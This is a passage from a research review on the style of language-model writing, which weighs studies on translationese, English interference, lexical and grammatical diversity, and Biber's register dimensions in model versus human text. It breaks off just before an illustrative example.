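Researchers also give different explanations for the density. According to *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025), people decide how much information to pack into a sentence by judging what their readers will understand, while ChatGPT has no communicative needs and can't judge those of its readers. But a base model has no communicative needs either, and Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3 wrote more like people, so something in later training must matter. Clark and colleagues propose that developers reward models for correct answers in mathematics and code,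 where brevity helps and clarity to a reader isn't rewarded, and that the resulting terse style spreads to ordinary prose.

The evidence from hedging for this view is mixed. Reinhart and colleagues note that earlier work found fewer expressions of certainty or doubt in ChatGPT's essays than in students'. In their own study, GPT-4o used words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, while Llama 3 used them less often.

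### A missing comparison

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) raise the doubts about similarity in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They respond to Liwei Jiang and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that models repeat themselves and one another when answering open-ended questions. Vanmassenhove cites the Jiang paper as evidence of convergence, so the criticism affects her argument too.

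Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a set of answers can only be homogeneous compared with something else. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. But two metaphors about time will be more similar to each other than to a paragraph about oxygen in the atmosphere, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. They found that much of the apparent sameness came from answering the same question, though some remained.

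Even that test includes no human answers. Most models compare time to a river, but human writers have also done so since Heraclitus. A model that repeats a popular metaphor may have a narrower range than the people it learned from, or it may reproduce their habits accurately. Only human answers to the same prompt could show which.

Schaeffer and colleagues criticize only the evidence in one paper about similarity of ideas. They agree that the models' metaphors cluster heavily around the river, and they leave open whether models are more alike than people.

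The criticism does not apply to all research on model style, because some studies have human baselines. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) started with published English and Czech writing. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text and kept the rest as the human continuation. Their benchmark compares a model's shift in style with the ordinary differences between the two parts of the human text. This is the kind of comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues ask for, applied to style instead of ideas.

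### What each answer predicts

Italics in the table mark predictions that follow from an answer but that its supporters have not made. The last column lists pairs of answers that can both be true.

| | Safe choices | English accent | Own style | Missing comparison | Can both be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Rare words and forms disappear over many texts | Word choice in other languages follows English | Formal words and favourite expressions; in 2026 models, rare combinations | No claim | Safe choices and own style, if a model repeats its favourites |
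| Grammar | Fewer kinds of construction | English patterns in other languages | More nouns, denser sentences | No claim | Safe choices and own style, if formal prose is the norm |
| Similarity between outputs | Answers converge within and across models | *No unusual similarity in English* | Shared drift, plus habits peculiar to each model | Unknown without human answers | Missing comparison and any other, since it concerns proof |
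| Viewpoint | Dominant views crowd out others | *English-speaking views in other languages* | Impersonal, with less personal experience | *Unknown without human answers* | Safe choices and English accent |
| Hedging | *More if caution decides; unchanged if frequency does* | *English habits in other languages* | Fewer expressions of certainty or doubt, but models differ | *Unknown without human answers* | Safe choices and own style, for different kinds of hedge |
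| English and other languages | Greater loss where words have many forms or web text is scarce | Effects mainly outside English | Clear in English, larger in Czech | No claim | Safe choices and English accent |
| Base and assistant models | Present in base models, stronger in assistants | *In both if pre-training is the cause; mainly in assistants if fine-tuning is* | Mainly in assistants | No claim | Safe choices and own style, if later training does most of the work |

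A model that makes safe choices can still have a distinct style. It could learn that formal prose seldom draws complaints and then use it everywhere. Each sentence would be typical of formal writing, but the answers as a whole would be repetitive, and a text message in that style would be odd. Models would then pull registers towards the formal end rather than the neutral middle that Redelinghuys looked for in translations. Whether this counts as normalization depends on the choice of norm, which experiments can't settle, though they can show whether the registers move closer together and in which direction.

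### Disagreements that evidence can settle

The share of content words is a fairly direct way to test whether models write like translators. Translators usually have a lower share than other authors, while researchers who describe model prose as dense expect models to have a higher one. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) suggests that models do have a higher share in scientific prose, though it describes its overall findings as mixed. Such a result would not necessarily refute Vanmassenhove's argument, which concerns how common a model's choices are. But if models' word combinations proved rarer than those of people writing the same kind of text, as Clark and colleagues maintain, she could still be right about ideas but not about phrasing.

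Researchers can test for an English accent by comparing a model's English with its writing in other languages. Interference from English can't explain a drift that is equally strong in English. They can also look at constructions where English and the other language differ, because there a model's writing has to move either towards English or towards the other language's usual pattern.

Base models can help show where safe choices come from. If a base model that draws words in proportion to their probability keeps the variety of human writing, then learning to predict text doesn't by itself remove rare forms. The cause would then be later training or the way developers select words from the model's predictions. If the base model has already lost rare forms, Vanmassenhove's broader claim about statistical models becomes more plausible. An accent that came only from supervised examples should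 be weak or absent in base models.

Human answers to the same prompts would settle most of the dispute about similarity, but they have become hard to collect. In a small trial, Schaeffer and colleagues gave three prompts to paid online participants, but discarded the results because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

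## Whether model outputs carry the marks of translation

Researchers can give a language model and a human translator the same source text, so differences between their translations can't come from the subject or genre. Most of the studies also include texts written directly in the target language, to check whether the human or model translations differ more from ordinary usage. Earlier, dedicated translation systems tended to simplify more than human translators, while general-purpose models from 2023 to 2025 mostly simplify less than human translators.

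### Models as translators

The 2021 study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues is now of historical interest, but it shows that a loss of variety can be small in a short passage and large across a whole collection. On all nine of the study's measures, the translation systems' output was less varied than the human text they had learned from. One measure, MTLD, is the average number of words before the type-token ratio falls to a set level, here 0.72. The human French scored 119.4 and the best system's French 115.7, only 3% less. Over the whole collection, however, the same system's type-token ratio was 31% below the human one. Any single page was therefore almost as varied as a person's, and the missing words were rare ones whose absence a reader would notice only across many pages. For instance, among the dictionary translations of "look" into Spanish, one system used *mirar* 4,002 times and never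 used *ojeada* (a glance).

General-purpose models have done better on vocabulary. In *An entropy-based study of Simplification in ChatGPT translations*, Yao and Fan (2025) compared GPT-4's English translations of Chinese government reports, novels and academic abstracts with those by Google Translate and professional translators. They used normalized entropy, which would equal 1 if a text used all its words equally often. GPT-4 scored about as high as texts originally written in English and higher than the human translators, and Google Translate scored lowest. When Yao and Fan applied the same measure to word classes (nouns, verbs and so on), all three scored below the original English texts, and GPT-4 and the human translators did not differ significantly. In their discussion, Yao and Fan rank ChatGPT's vocabulary below the human translators', but their figures show the reverse.

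The English originals are a weak standard because Yao and Fan matched the Chinese government reports with State of the Union addresses, which are speeches written for a television audience. The comparison among the translators is sounder, except that length may affect the scores. GPT-4's versions of the political texts were 19% shorter than the human ones, and shorter texts tend to score higher on this scale. But the academic translations were almost equal in length, and GPT-4 still scored higher on those, with 0.867 against 0.850.

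In *Does LLM translation align with translation universals?*, Jiang (2025) examined sentence structure in Chinese translations of 799 English texts from fifteen genres. The translations were produced by OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025. One measure was the mean distance between each word and the word it depends on grammatically. In "She read the long letter", "letter" depends on "read", three words away. "The" is two words from "letter", "long" is one word from "letter", and "she" is one word from "read", so the mean distance is 7/4, or 1.75. A second measure counts grammatical steps down from the main verb. "Letter" is one step below "read", and "long" is two. Jiang treats greater distance and depth as signs of complexity.

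The table sets the two studies side by side. Lower numbers mean simpler language in every row.

| Task and model | Measure | Human translators | Model | Original texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, GPT-4 | Evenness of vocabulary | 0.847 | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| Chinese to English, GPT-4 | Evenness of word classes | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.795 |
| English to Chinese, o3-mini | Distance between dependent words | 2.55 | 3.17 | 3.68 |
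| English to Chinese, o3-mini | Depth below the main verb | 1.99 | 2.55 | 3.04 |

On Jiang's measures, o3-mini's Chinese was 14% to 16% simpler than original Chinese, and the human translations were 31% to 35% simpler. The human translations were simpler than the model's text in all fifteen genres. However, most of the translators were amateurs who translated articles for a crowdsourcing website. Jiang mentions an earlier study of professionally published translations in which academic texts were more complex than original Chinese, so professional translations might have been closer to the model's text in complexity, or even more complex.

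One of Jiang's examples suggests what the model did differently. A long English sentence describes an article by Hillary Clinton that revived Japanese resentment of a trip Bill Clinton had made to China. The human translator split it into two sentences and put the Japanese reaction at the end. o3-mini kept everything in one sentence, with a mean distance of 4.12 words, compared with 2.94 for the translator's version. It also misidentified Bill Clinton as Hillary's father. Jiang concludes that people actively reorganize difficult sentences to save effort, which a model doesn't need to do.

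That seems a fair account of the example, but it doesn't fit Jiang's other explanation, that both groups wrote simpler Chinese because of interference from English, whose sentences are structurally simpler. If so, the translator that stayed closest to the English should have written the simplest Chinese, yet o3-mini stayed closer and wrote the more complex version. Literalness is therefore probably not what simplified the human translations. A model that simplifies less may also just be copying the sentence boundaries of its source, which doesn't make its Chinese more natural.

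Human translators were also the more conservative group in *Is human translation more conservative than machine translation?* (2025), another study of Chinese-to-English translation. In every register, they preferred the standard or formal option more than both machines and original writers did. Machines were more conservative than original writers only in news and fiction, and the degree varied by platform. The human result supports Pym's idea that translators avoid risk. It also means that a model could translate more like an ordinary English writer than a human translator does, at least in formality.

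In the newest comparison, *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation* (Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove, 2026), four models translated 1,000 English sentences each of news, literature and poetry into Dutch. The oldest, a 2020 translation model called mBART, had the least varied vocabulary on nearly every measure. The other three were Jamba 1.5 and GPT-4o, from 2024, and DeepSeek R1, from 2025. In literature, their type-token ratios (0.207 to 0.209) were about the same as that of the human Dutch (0.206). In news, their ratios were slightly lower (0.223 to 0.227, against 0.232), although two of the three scored marginally higher than the human Dutch on MTLD, another measure of vocabulary variety.

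Poetry was the clear exception, with MTLD scores of 152 to 162 for the newer models and 183 for the human text. But the human text consisted of original Dutch poems, and the models worked from English translations of them. The models therefore scored lower than the original poets, but nobody measured how a human translator would have scored working from the same English. Some of the variety may already have been lost in the translation into English.

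### Literal wording

Text with a varied vocabulary can still sound foreign. For *Lost in Literalism*, expert translators marked every passage that read unnaturally in translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several smaller models. They marked more than a fifth of the text in around 45% of the English-to-Chinese translations and 51% of the German-to-English ones. Word-for-word sentence structure accounted for more of the marked passages than odd phrases did.

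These faults are the opposite of normalization. One model translated a German phrase as "gain more quality of life", where an English writer would say "improve the quality of life". The researchers checked such cases with perplexity, which is higher for wording that a language model predicts poorly. The literal version scored 620.5 and the ordinary one 27.6, so the translation model did not choose the likelier English here.

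GPT-4 could produce more ordinary wording when the researchers asked it to translate and then polish the result. The share of translations with substantial problems fell from 43% to 25%. Asking for a natural style in the original instruction didn't reliably help. The researchers infer that training had taught the models to treat "translate" as a request to stay close to the source.

Newer models are less literal, though not consistently. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) collects 600 sentences from English film subtitles that an older system, OPUS-MT, had translated awkwardly. GPT-5, from 2025, translated the same sentences. The annotators judged its translation to be as acceptable as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in another 36 sentences. Because they had chosen sentences that are hard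 for machines to translate, GPT-5 would presumably do better on ordinary text.

GPT-5's translations show both of Toury's tendencies. For "it's got good bones", said of a house, OPUS-MT translated "bones" literally. GPT-5 wrote *Den har bra grundförutsättningar*, roughly "it has good basic prerequisites", which keeps the sense but loses the image. The annotators suggested *stomme*, the frame of a building, as an idiomatic alternative. But when policemen tell a suspect "We could make you look clean", GPT-5 translated "clean" with the Swedish word for free of dirt, so a Swedish reader could miss the point. Kenny counted how often translators replace authors' invented words. Repeating that count with a current model would show far more about normalization than another comparison of type-token ratios.

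### Free writing in five languages

A model that writes freely has no source text to translate, so traces of translation in its output need a different explanation. Valentini and colleagues looked for these traces with a method from translation studies. They collected European Parliament speeches in German, Spanish and Greek, half original and half translated from English by people, and cut them into passages of about 2,000 tokens. The English collection paired originals with translations from ten languages. For Pashto, they used Wikipedia articles.

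For each language they trained a classifier, a program like Volansky's that sorts passages into originals and translations. It uses mostly the same features and gives each a weight, positive if the feature suggests translation and negative if it suggests original writing. The training data contained no machine-written text, which matters because a classifier trained on a particular system's translations can learn that system's quirks. In *Analysing Translation Artifacts*, by Sizov, España-Bonet and colleagues (2024), classifiers told originals from human translations with 79% accuracy, and from the translations of ten machine systems with 83% to 94%. Some of that difference may come from quirks unrelated to translation.

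On human text, Valentini and colleagues' classifiers were more than 99% accurate in every language except Pashto, where they were 87.5% accurate. They also generalized well to machine translation, flagging between 78% and 100% of Gemini's and Llama's translations of human-written texts, depending on the language.

In the free-writing test, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, both from the winter of 2024–25, continued a speech from its opening sentence. The classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German passages and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. The models' Greek and Pashto looked less translated than their German and Spanish, and their English showed only a modest effect.

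Valentini and colleagues repeated the test on a stricter version of the parliamentary data, which includes only speeches by confirmed native speakers. The English effect almost disappeared. The classifier still labeled the models' German as translated more often than their English, by 18 to 26 percentage points. If the English rate was close to zero, the German rate on this dataset was about a fifth to a quarter, well below 60%. The stricter classifier is also less sensitive, since it recognized only 76% of Gemini's actual translations into German and 61% of Llama's. The direction of the result was the same on both datasets, but the 60% figure depends on the dataset and doesn't measure the share of German chatbot prose that sounds translated.

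Native speakers noticed less than the classifier did. A German reader flagged 37.5% of the sampled Llama sentences as translated and none of the Gemini sentences. In Spanish the figure was 28.6% for each model. These results fit Valentini and colleagues' suggestion that preference training removes the oddities people notice, but the sample is too small to confirm it. The researchers drew 60 sentences per language, divided among nine kinds of text, and the percentages imply seven or eight sentences for each model. If a quarter of Gemini's sentences sounded translated, a sample of seven would contain none that did about 13% of the time. The reader also saw one sentence at a time, while the classifier could count small words across 2,000 tokens.

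### What the classifiers respond to

The German classifier can't separate normalization from interference, because the translations it was trained on showed both and all came from English. But it probably responds more to interference, since its features include the sequences of word classes that Volansky linked to the source language.

Frequent use of *auch* ("also") is the strongest single sign that a German text was not translated. Both translators and models use it less than native speakers of German do, much as translators into Finnish underuse *-kin* and *-han*. This counts against the idea that models exaggerate whatever is typical of German. But the models avoided *äußerst* ("extremely"), a rarer word that marks translated German, which fits the idea that training removes conspicuous habits first.

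The English results support the same conclusion. The main English classifier was trained on translations from ten languages, so it should detect habits that translators share whatever the source language. If models had those habits, their English should also look translated, but on the stricter data it hardly does. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that models write like translators in general, at least in grammar and function words. These features don't capture whether the models' ideas or images are more conventional.

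Style could also account for part of the German result. *Auch* is common in speech, and a model that writes dense, informational prose would use it less even without exposure to English. The English classifier is only a partial check on this, because the features that separate originals from translations differ between the languages. Llama's Spanish shows how style can distort the classifier's results. Llama used the article *el* less than half as often as people or Gemini did, and frequent *el* is a sign of translated Spanish. The classifier found less translationese when Llama wrote in English and Google Translate put the text into Spanish than when Llama wrote directly in Spanish, whereas a measure of translation alone should have shown the opposite.

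A more basic problem is the prompts, which Valentini and colleagues built around the first sentences of English speeches and then put through Google Translate. Native speakers of German and Spanish rewrote the task description to keep translated phrasing out of the instructions, but the paper doesn't mention anyone rewriting the opening sentences. The models apparently had to continue a machine-translated sentence "using the same style", except in English, where the opening was original. So the languages in which the models' writing looked most translated were also languages in which the prompt contained translated text.

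One translated opening sentence may have little effect on a passage of 2,000 tokens. The Greek openings also went through Google Translate, yet the models' Greek looked less translated than their German, which suggests that the openings are not the whole explanation. Still, a model that follows its instructions well should pick up the style of the sentence it continues. Repeating the test with openings from speeches first given in German would take little work and would show how much of the gap between German and English remains.

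Guo and colleagues used a different method on an earlier model and also found evidence of an English accent, though their results don't establish how strong it is. In sentence structure, the Chinese written by Llama 3.1 (2024) was closer to human English than to human Chinese. Models from the French company Mistral wrote relatively natural French, which Guo and colleagues tentatively attribute to better French training text.

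### English inside the model

If the accent is real, it may come from models working internally in English. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports that several studies, including one by Chris Wendler and colleagues on Llama 2, have converged on the view that models do this internal "English-thinking".

The evidence comes from a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its successive layers produce for each word. Normally the model converts only the last layer's hidden state into a prediction of the next word. A method called the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer to see which words come out. When Wendler and colleagues used it on Llama 2, English words appeared in the middle layers even though neither the prompt nor the answer was in English.

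*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) extended the test to newer models. In translation tasks between non-English languages, Llama 2 (2023) still assigned a fairly high probability to the English word for the concept. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 (2024) and weakest in Apertus (2025), both of which are more multilingual than Llama 2.

Bayazit and colleagues then examined the same hidden states in two other ways. The first, a tuned lens, corrects for the difference in format between early layers and the input to the final step. With that correction, the language of the task mostly replaced English. The second method compares each hidden state with the typical hidden states of each language, without converting it to words. It also found less English than the logit lens did. For Llama 3.1, a close relative of the Llama 3.3 that Valentini and colleagues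 tested, the logit lens showed strong English where the hidden states already bore more resemblance to those typical of the task's language. They therefore warn against treating any of these methods as a direct view of the language a model works in.

Resemblance to English is ambiguous evidence of translation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that the hidden states of a reasoning model, R1-Qwen-32B, were closer to English for widely used languages than for rarer ones. That would fit the finding that German and Spanish look more translated than Pashto. But the paper compared the hidden states with those for English, and the widely used languages might also be close to one another. They could share a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language, which other researchers believe they have found in the middle layers.

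English in the middle layers also does not by itself explain why *auch* appears too rarely in the output. A bilingual person can learn a fact in English and report it in ordinary German. For internal English to explain the word frequencies, it would have to influence the choice of small grammatical words near the end of processing, where Bayazit and colleagues found the target language most visible. None of these studies has shown that it does.

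### Translated text in the training data

Translated training text could produce the same accent without any internal translation. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* describes a controlled test for this kind of effect, using very small models that were each trained only on English that another model had translated from one of 24 languages. A further model was trained on ordinary English web pages.

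The model trained on native English predicted native English better than any model trained on translations. With a gigabyte of training text each, the native model had a perplexity of 15.3 on English web pages, and the best translation-trained model, whose source language was Swedish, had 21.0. In a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, the native model was right 75.4% of the time, the Swedish-source model 74.4% and the Arabic-source model 70.9%. Models with similar source languages also predicted each other's training text better, so the models had learned patterns that each source language left in the translations.

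The experiment shows that translated text can shape a model, but not how much it has shaped large models, which are also trained on huge amounts of native writing. Pages translated from Swedish cover different subjects from American web pages, which would raise the perplexity even if the translations were flawless. The experiment also measured only the models' predictions and didn't examine text they generated.

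*Lost in Literalism* provides evidence from an intervention on supervised fine-tuning data. Translators checked 500 example translations from a widely used training set and found that unnatural wording took up more than a fifth of the text in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones. When the researchers polished the examples before training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on them, the models' translations became more natural. This directly shows that unnatural wording in the training examples makes the models' output less natural, but only when the models are translating.

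The Swedish sentences provide evidence a little closer to free writing. Kunz and colleagues tested whether several smaller models assigned a higher probability to the awkward machine translation of each sentence or to the human alternative. The models often favoured the awkward one, and did so more when given the English sentence, as one would expect if the source pulls them towards literal wording. But the preference often remained without the English. Translated Swedish in the training data would explain that, as would a lasting influence of English inside the model. The machine translations may also contain more common words, which would make them more probable for a reason closer to normalization.

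Greek and Pashto should help decide between the training-data and internal-English explanations, but researchers disagree about what to expect from them. Valentini and colleagues suggest that less translated text exists in these languages. Yet *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* cites evidence that machine translation makes up an especially large share of the web in languages with few resources. If that holds for Pashto, the training-data explanation predicts more traces of translation there than in German. The internal-English explanation also fits Pashto poorly, since it predicts that a model relies on English most in the languages it handles worst. Other features of these languages, such as flexible word order, may matter more than either explanation allows. The Pashto classifier was also the least accurate, and some of the Wikipedia articles treated as original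 Pashto may have been translations.

The training-data explanation currently has better support, because researchers have changed the data and seen the models change. Nobody has yet shown that altering a model's internal use of English makes its German more like text originally written in German. An experiment could test this by suppressing the English-like part of the hidden states while the model writes, then counting words such as *auch* again.

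Valentini and colleagues propose studying models whose developers have documented their training data. Apertus would be a good candidate, since its developers are open about its data and it shows little sign of working internally in English. If its German resembled translated text as much as Llama's does, internal English would be an unlikely cause. A stricter experiment would train two models entirely in German, one on native texts and the other on translations matched for subject, and have both write freely. Neither could work internally in English, so if only the model trained on translations underused *auch*, training on translated text would be enough to produce that feature of translated German.

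## Whether model prose is simpler and more conventional in words and grammar

Researchers can compare how varied model and human writing are in the same language by looking at how many different words, phrases and constructions each contains. They can also look at how far model writing departs from what people usually write in the same situation. Repetitive writing isn't always conventional. Weather forecasts sound just as listeners expect, but Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, which is also repetitive, sounds like almost nothing else. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, cites J. M. Coetzee's finding that the first half of *Lessness* uses 166 different words and the second half adds none.

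### Variety of words

Most early studies found a less varied vocabulary in model text than in human text. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, reviewed 44 studies and cite seven that found lower lexical diversity in model text and only two that found higher. But 25 of the 44 used GPT-3.5, 40 used English, and only nine tried more than one wording of the prompt. In one of the reviewed studies, Herbold and colleagues compared two models on the same kind of essay and found that GPT-3.5 used a less varied vocabulary than the human writers, while GPT-4 used a more varied one.

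The clearest exception comes from Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* They had 240 people write essays on whether broad knowledge is better than specialization, and had four ChatGPT models write thirty each on the same question. To correct for length, they counted the different words in a sliding 50-word window, treating all forms of a word as one. The human groups averaged between 38.3 and 38.7 different words per window. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 41.3 and 41.5, and the two models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini, averaged 44.2 and 45.0.

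The human figures may be low for this kind of essay. Kendro and colleagues paid a flat fee, so some participants may have hurried, and people with doctorates scored no higher than people who had only finished school. The prompt may also not have called for much vocabulary. But model texts also had the more varied vocabulary in a second exception, from *Human vs. LLM Creativity*. In one group of creative writing, they scored 191 on MTLD, the length-corrected measure of vocabulary variety used in some of the translation studies, and human texts scored 97.

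Newer models may have a richer vocabulary, but measuring variety in 50-word windows can't detect a word that recurs in every essay. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o, from 2024, used "tapestry" about 155 times as often as people did. The word appeared in 23% of its texts, and "amidst" in 27%. Using "tapestry" once makes a single text slightly more varied, so the repetition is noticeable only across many texts, which is where Vanmassenhove expects the loss of variety to appear.

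### Variety of phrases

Massaro measured repetition using the type-token ratio for sequences of one to four words. He compared *The Inner Life of an AI*, a memoir that Forrest Xiao assembled from ChatGPT's answers in 2022, with an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*. He also compared two mixed collections of eight million words each, one written by people and the other by various models.

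| Type-token ratio | Single words | Two-word sequences | Three-word sequences | Four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memoir | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Henry Adams | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Model collection | 0.006 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Human collection | 0.015 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

Adams rarely repeats a four-word sequence, while ChatGPT's memoir uses "despite these challenges" 16 times and "I began to" more than fifty times. It also uses "as an AI" 110 times, partly because of its subject. But Adams is a hard standard to meet, and a book assembled from separate answers will keep starting over.

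The larger collections are a better test, but the model collection came from giving a number of prompts to several models. Answers to the same prompt share wording as well as a topic, so some of the repetition may come from the prompts. The prompts are a less likely explanation for "one of the most", which the models wrote 2,787 times and people 870 times. A writer can use that phrase in ten essays that make ten different points, so it doesn't follow that models with fewer phrases also express fewer ideas, as Massaro concludes.

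Models also repeat grammatical patterns. Shaib and colleagues counted sequences of parts of speech and found that models reused them more than people did, according to *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text* (2025). In a study that Terčon and Dobrovoljc summarize, McCoy and colleagues found that models produced fewer new short sequences than people but more new sequences of over six words, so the repetition doesn't mean that models copy long passages.

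### News writing by two generations of models

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, measured grammatical variety in more detail. They collected opening paragraphs of New York Times articles from 2023 and 2025, and had models write their own from the headline and first three words. The older models were 2023 base versions of LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral, and the newer ones were the 2024 assistant models Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B v0.3 and GPT-4o.

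A computer grammar of English, which linguists wrote by hand, then analysed every sentence. It labels each phrase with a construction and each word with a "lexical type". A lexical type is a detailed grammatical class, such as a verb that takes a "that" clause, so "lexical diversity" in this study doesn't mean richness of vocabulary. Gude and colleagues computed two indices, which ecologists use to measure how varied the species in a habitat are. The Shannon index is the entropy *H*, with constructions or lexical types in place of words. The Simpson index is

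*D* = 1 − Σ *p*²,

where *p* is the share of all phrases (or words) that belong to one type. *D* is the probability that two items drawn at random belong to different types. Suppose a text uses four constructions equally often. Then *H* is 1.39 and *D* is 0.75. If one construction takes 70% of the text and the others 10% each, *H* falls to 0.94 and *D* to 0.48. Rare types affect *D* less, because squaring a small share makes it tiny.

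The Times journalists used the most varied constructions in both years. The 2023 base models used the most varied lexical types, ahead of the journalists. The newer assistants were less varied than the older models on both measures. The newer models also used a much narrower range of punctuation. GPT-4o wrote very few semicolons, quotations or em dashes, although chatbots have a reputation for using em dashes.

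None of this made the newer models' sentences short:

| Opening paragraphs | Average sentence length (tokens) | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Seconds to analyse a sentence of 36–40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 2023 and 2025 | 22 | 32–33% | 28–30 |
| Base models, 2023 | 18–19 | 35–39% | 24–30 |
| Assistant models, 2024 | 26–30 | 1–4% | 17–25 |

In the last column, which compares sentences of similar length, the program needed less time for the assistants' sentences, probably because they use fewer unusual or ambiguous structures. The assistants therefore wrote longer sentences from a smaller set of patterns, and almost never wrote a short one.

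The prompts could account for part of the difference between the generations. Base models continued the text, while Gude and colleagues told the assistants to act as professional journalists and write one paragraph of several sentences, for example two or three. Someone who has to fit a news story into two or three sentences will probably write long ones.

A lack of facts could also have reduced variety. A reporter knows who was hurt and where, but the models had only a headline. Base models freely invent names, dates and quotations, which add to the variety of constructions. The assistants avoided such details, and Gude and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the assistants not to make things up. Giving every model the reporter's notes would show how much of the lost variety comes from caution about facts. The sampling settings for all the models also excluded the least likely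 words, which would tend to reduce variety further.

### Biber's dimensions

To measure distance from human norms, most researchers use the description of what is normal in each register that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. Biber counted 67 features, such as past-tense verbs, contractions and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development"), in texts from 23 registers. He then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups features whose frequencies rise and fall together, to identify six dimensions. One runs from involved language, as in conversation, to informational language, as in official documents. The others concern narrative, explicit reference, persuasion, abstract style, and whether a speaker seems to elaborate while talking.

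A text's score on a dimension has the general form

score = Σ *w* (*x* − *m*) / *s*,

where *x* is how often a feature occurs in the text, *m* is its average in a reference collection, and *s* is its standard deviation there. The weight *w* is positive for features of one end of the dimension and negative for features of the other.

A simplified score for the involved–informational dimension might use two features, with weights of 1 for "you" and −1 for nouns. Suppose the reference texts average 10 uses of "you" per thousand words (standard deviation 5) and 180 nouns (standard deviation 30). A chat between friends with 20 uses of "you" and 150 nouns scores 2 + 1 = 3. A council report with no "you" and 240 nouns scores −2 − 2 = −4. Neither score is better, but a chat that scored −4 would be very strange.

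### Distance from human writing

In a study published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in February 2025, Reinhart and colleagues gave models about 500 words of a human text and compared the models' next 500 words with the writer's own. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people. These clauses are built on an "-ing" verb, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". GPT-4o also used nominalizations 2.1 times as often and joined phrases with "and" 1.9 times as often. The assistant versions of Llama 3 also used these constructions more often than people, while the base versions stayed close to human rates.

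Evidence from news writing gives some support for the contrast between base models and assistants. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, the source of Gude and colleagues' 2023 material, found that the base models used fewer nouns and adjectives and more pronouns than journalists did, so not all language models use nouns heavily.

The assistants combined habits from different registers and used the combination everywhere, so they didn't simply write like officials or academics either. GPT-4o used the passive without a named agent ("the window was broken") about half as often as people did, although such passives are common in academic prose. Reinhart and colleagues point out that words such as "tapestry" and "camaraderie" would be unremarkable in some novels, but readers don't expect them in newspapers or research articles.

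Milička and colleagues scored texts from sixteen models on Biber's six dimensions. The models ranged from davinci-002, a base model OpenAI released in 2023, to GPT-4.5 from 2025. In English, most models moved towards informational language, explicit reference and a less abstract style. The less abstract style fits GPT-4o's avoidance of passives, because Biber's abstract dimension depends largely on them, even though it seems to contradict the finding about nominalizations. The models stayed fairly close to the human texts on narrative and elaboration. Their style did not change systematically when they drew words in proportion to their probability instead of always picking the most probable one.

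People's style also drifts within a text. The second parts of the human-written English texts were more informational than the first. Milička and colleagues therefore divided each model's average shift by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts, then combined the dimensions into one score. The base version of Llama 3.1 had an English score comparable to the difference between the two human parts. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus from 2024, scored close to 40. In English, even the worst models scored barely higher than that.

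The scores for the two languages aren't fully comparable. The standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, and there were 676 Czech texts and 500 English ones. The Czech score also combines eight dimensions, while the English score combines six. If the underlying shifts were equal, these differences would raise the Czech scores by about a third. That is too little to explain why the best Czech result was about as bad as the worst English ones, so the models probably imitate Czech styles less well than English ones.

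Continuing a human text is an easier test, since the model can copy that text's style. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) instead described a situation and had the model infer the style. For stories, for example, they told the model it was taking part in an online writing forum. They tested seven assistant models from 2024 and 2025 (versions of Llama, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Apertus) on conversation, research articles, how-to guides, stories and BBC news.

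Maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic used to compare whole collections of texts, accounts for the spread and combination of features as well as their averages. It is zero only if two distributions are identical. Two random samples of 600 human texts usually differed by less than 0.0025. Every model's texts differed from the human texts by more than that in every register, and conversation was especially hard to match. Showing the models up to three human examples helped only a little. Larger models were not reliably closer to the human texts. The two Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news.

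Nieth and colleagues also found that participial clauses and nominalizations were more common in model text than in human text in all five registers, except when the Qwen models wrote stories. Because the study used different models, prompts and texts from Reinhart's, these two differences are among the best-supported findings about assistant models up to 2025.

### One passage through both tests

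Two invented accounts of the same event, each 22 words long, show how prose can be complex and formulaic at once. Someone might tell a neighbour:

> The council shut the library in May because the roof leaked. Some people complained, and two of them wrote to the paper.

An account in the style that Reinhart and colleagues describe might read:

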